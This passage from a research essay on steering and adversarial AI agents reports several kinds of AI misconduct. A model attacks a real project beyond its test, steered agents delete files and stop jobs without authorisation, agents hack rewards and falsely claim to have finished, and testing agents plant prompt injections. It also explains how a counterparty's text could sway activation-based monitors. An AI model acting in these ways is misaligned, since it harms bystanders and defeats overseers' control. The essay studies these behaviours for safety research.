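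AISI's later study of the July incident found less effect. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI edited a summary of the model's earlier work to say that the model's target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. The difference could come from the incident, the wording or where in the context the statement appeared. The model matters too. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's replays of the same incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A sentence or vector that restrains one model may therefore have little effect on another.

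### Talking an agent off its route

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified New York where 150 Blue agents try to reach their destinations while 100 Red agents try to mislead them, through conversation alone, into passing advertising billboards. Blue agents can't see who is Red, and they also receive honest advice from one another. All the agents start as copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. After each of ten rounds, the researchers retrained both sides on the results, so each side faced an opponent that adapted.

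Blue agents refused more than 90% of Red suggestions to go straight to a billboard, but 70.7% of the agents still visited one in the best round for safety. Repetition may be part of the explanation, since an agent that accepts one bad suggestion in ten has a 72% chance of accepting at least one of twelve. But Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to delayed or indirect influence, where an agent declines the suggestion and reaches a billboard later. Their measure also counts every billboard visit, including any that would have happened without Red agents.

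Testing whether these agents reject bad advice in a single position would have made them look safe. Training raised the share of agents that reached their destination from 46.0% to 57.3%, but the round with the most arrivals did not have the fewest billboard visits.

Nobody added a vector to the Blue agents, but one that made them more suspicious would probably involve the same trade-off. Suppose an agent follows 10% of hostile suggestions and 60% of helpful ones, and the vector lowers the log-odds of following any suggestion by 1. The rates fall to about 4% and 36%, so the agent follows six fewer of every hundred hostile suggestions and 24 fewer of every hundred helpful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of suggestion is and how much damage a hostile one does.

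Defenders of computer networks can also use hostile text. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) had decoy services return text designed to mislead language models attacking a network, and they report that this worked more than 95% of the time. The method may do worse against models newer than the 2024 ones they tested, or against attackers who expect the trick and filter what their agents read.

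Attacking agents can also plant text. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), planting prompt injections, which are instructions placed where another AI system will read them, was among the actions AISI documented in July. Two agents that exchange text can therefore shift each other's activations while the steering vectors their owners apply stay constant.

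### Simulated networks with fixed rules

Cyber-defence simulations lie between board games and these open environments. CybORG, a simulator first developed by Australian defence researchers, models a computer network in which an attacker and a defender take turns choosing from lists of actions. The defender sees alerts but, unlike a chess player, not everything the opponent has done. The rules are fixed, as in chess, so researchers can play thousands of games and score them exactly. CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for automated defenders.

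In the second challenge, the defender protects 13 machines across three parts of a network. It loses 10 points on each turn that the attacker disrupts the most important server, and 1 point each time it restores a machine, because restoring interrupts the people using it. One scripted attacker knows the layout and goes straight for the server, while another has to explore.

Learned defenders can hold off these scripts well, but the scripts are fixed. Some of the strongest entries trained a separate defence against each script and chose which to use from the attacker's first few moves. An attacker that opened like one script and continued like the other could trigger the wrong defence.

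Researchers have since applied the double oracle method to such simulations. The attacker and defender take turns learning an approximate best response to the strategies the other has developed so far. This takes far more computation than training against a scripted opponent. As with the trained adversaries in Go, failing to find a winning attack doesn't prove none exists.

This simulation would be a good place to test activation steering against an adaptive opponent. A vector that made the defender quicker to restore machines might help against both scripted attackers, but an attacker that learned this habit could set off false alarms and make the defender lose a point each time. Researchers could measure that loss by training attackers against steered and unsteered copies of the same defender. The simulation wouldn't show whether steering leads to actions outside its predefined list, or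 what happens when the attacker can write to the defender.

### The nearest experiments to steering a cyber agent

A brief search found no study that adds a steering vector to an agent while it attacks or defends a network and then measures how well it does. The closest experiments are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to selected organisations in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic made emotion vectors from stories about characters who felt those emotions. Adding vectors for positive emotions increased the model's destructive actions, while adding vectors for negative emotions reduced them. According to *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, these experiments used earlier versions of the model and counted actions such as deleting files without authorisation and stopping running jobs.

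These results concern the agent's own carelessness, not its success against an opponent. But they suggest that adding a vector to make a network defender's reports more cheerful could also make the defender more likely to delete something important. A test that scored only the reports would not detect this.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) finds a direction associated with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score without doing the task properly. It subtracts this direction while the agent works, either on every step or only when a monitoring score passes a threshold. It compares results on both unwanted behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished, and success at the task. Subtracting the direction only when needed should do less damage to ordinary work. But if the monitoring score depends on activations, a counterparty's text could change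 the score and so influence when the subtraction happens.

Another safeguard is to limit how much steering changes the policy at run time, as *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) does for agents built on small language models. Before each token (a word or part of a word), it picks the largest steering strength that keeps the KL divergence below a threshold. But the divergences add up across tokens, so with a threshold of 0.01 per token, the total for a 50-token command could reach 0.5. The earlier formula would then allow the steered agent up to a 39% chance of issuing a command that the unsteered agent would never issue.

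Researchers could adapt Anthropic's replays to compare a steering vector with a written instruction. They could start two copies of an open-weights model from the same decision point, giving one a written reminder of its scope and the other a vector that changes the probabilities of its next actions as much as the reminder does. They could then let both copies continue for hundreds of actions to see which influence lasts longer. In a final round, an opponent that had practised against each copy could choose the text that copy reads.
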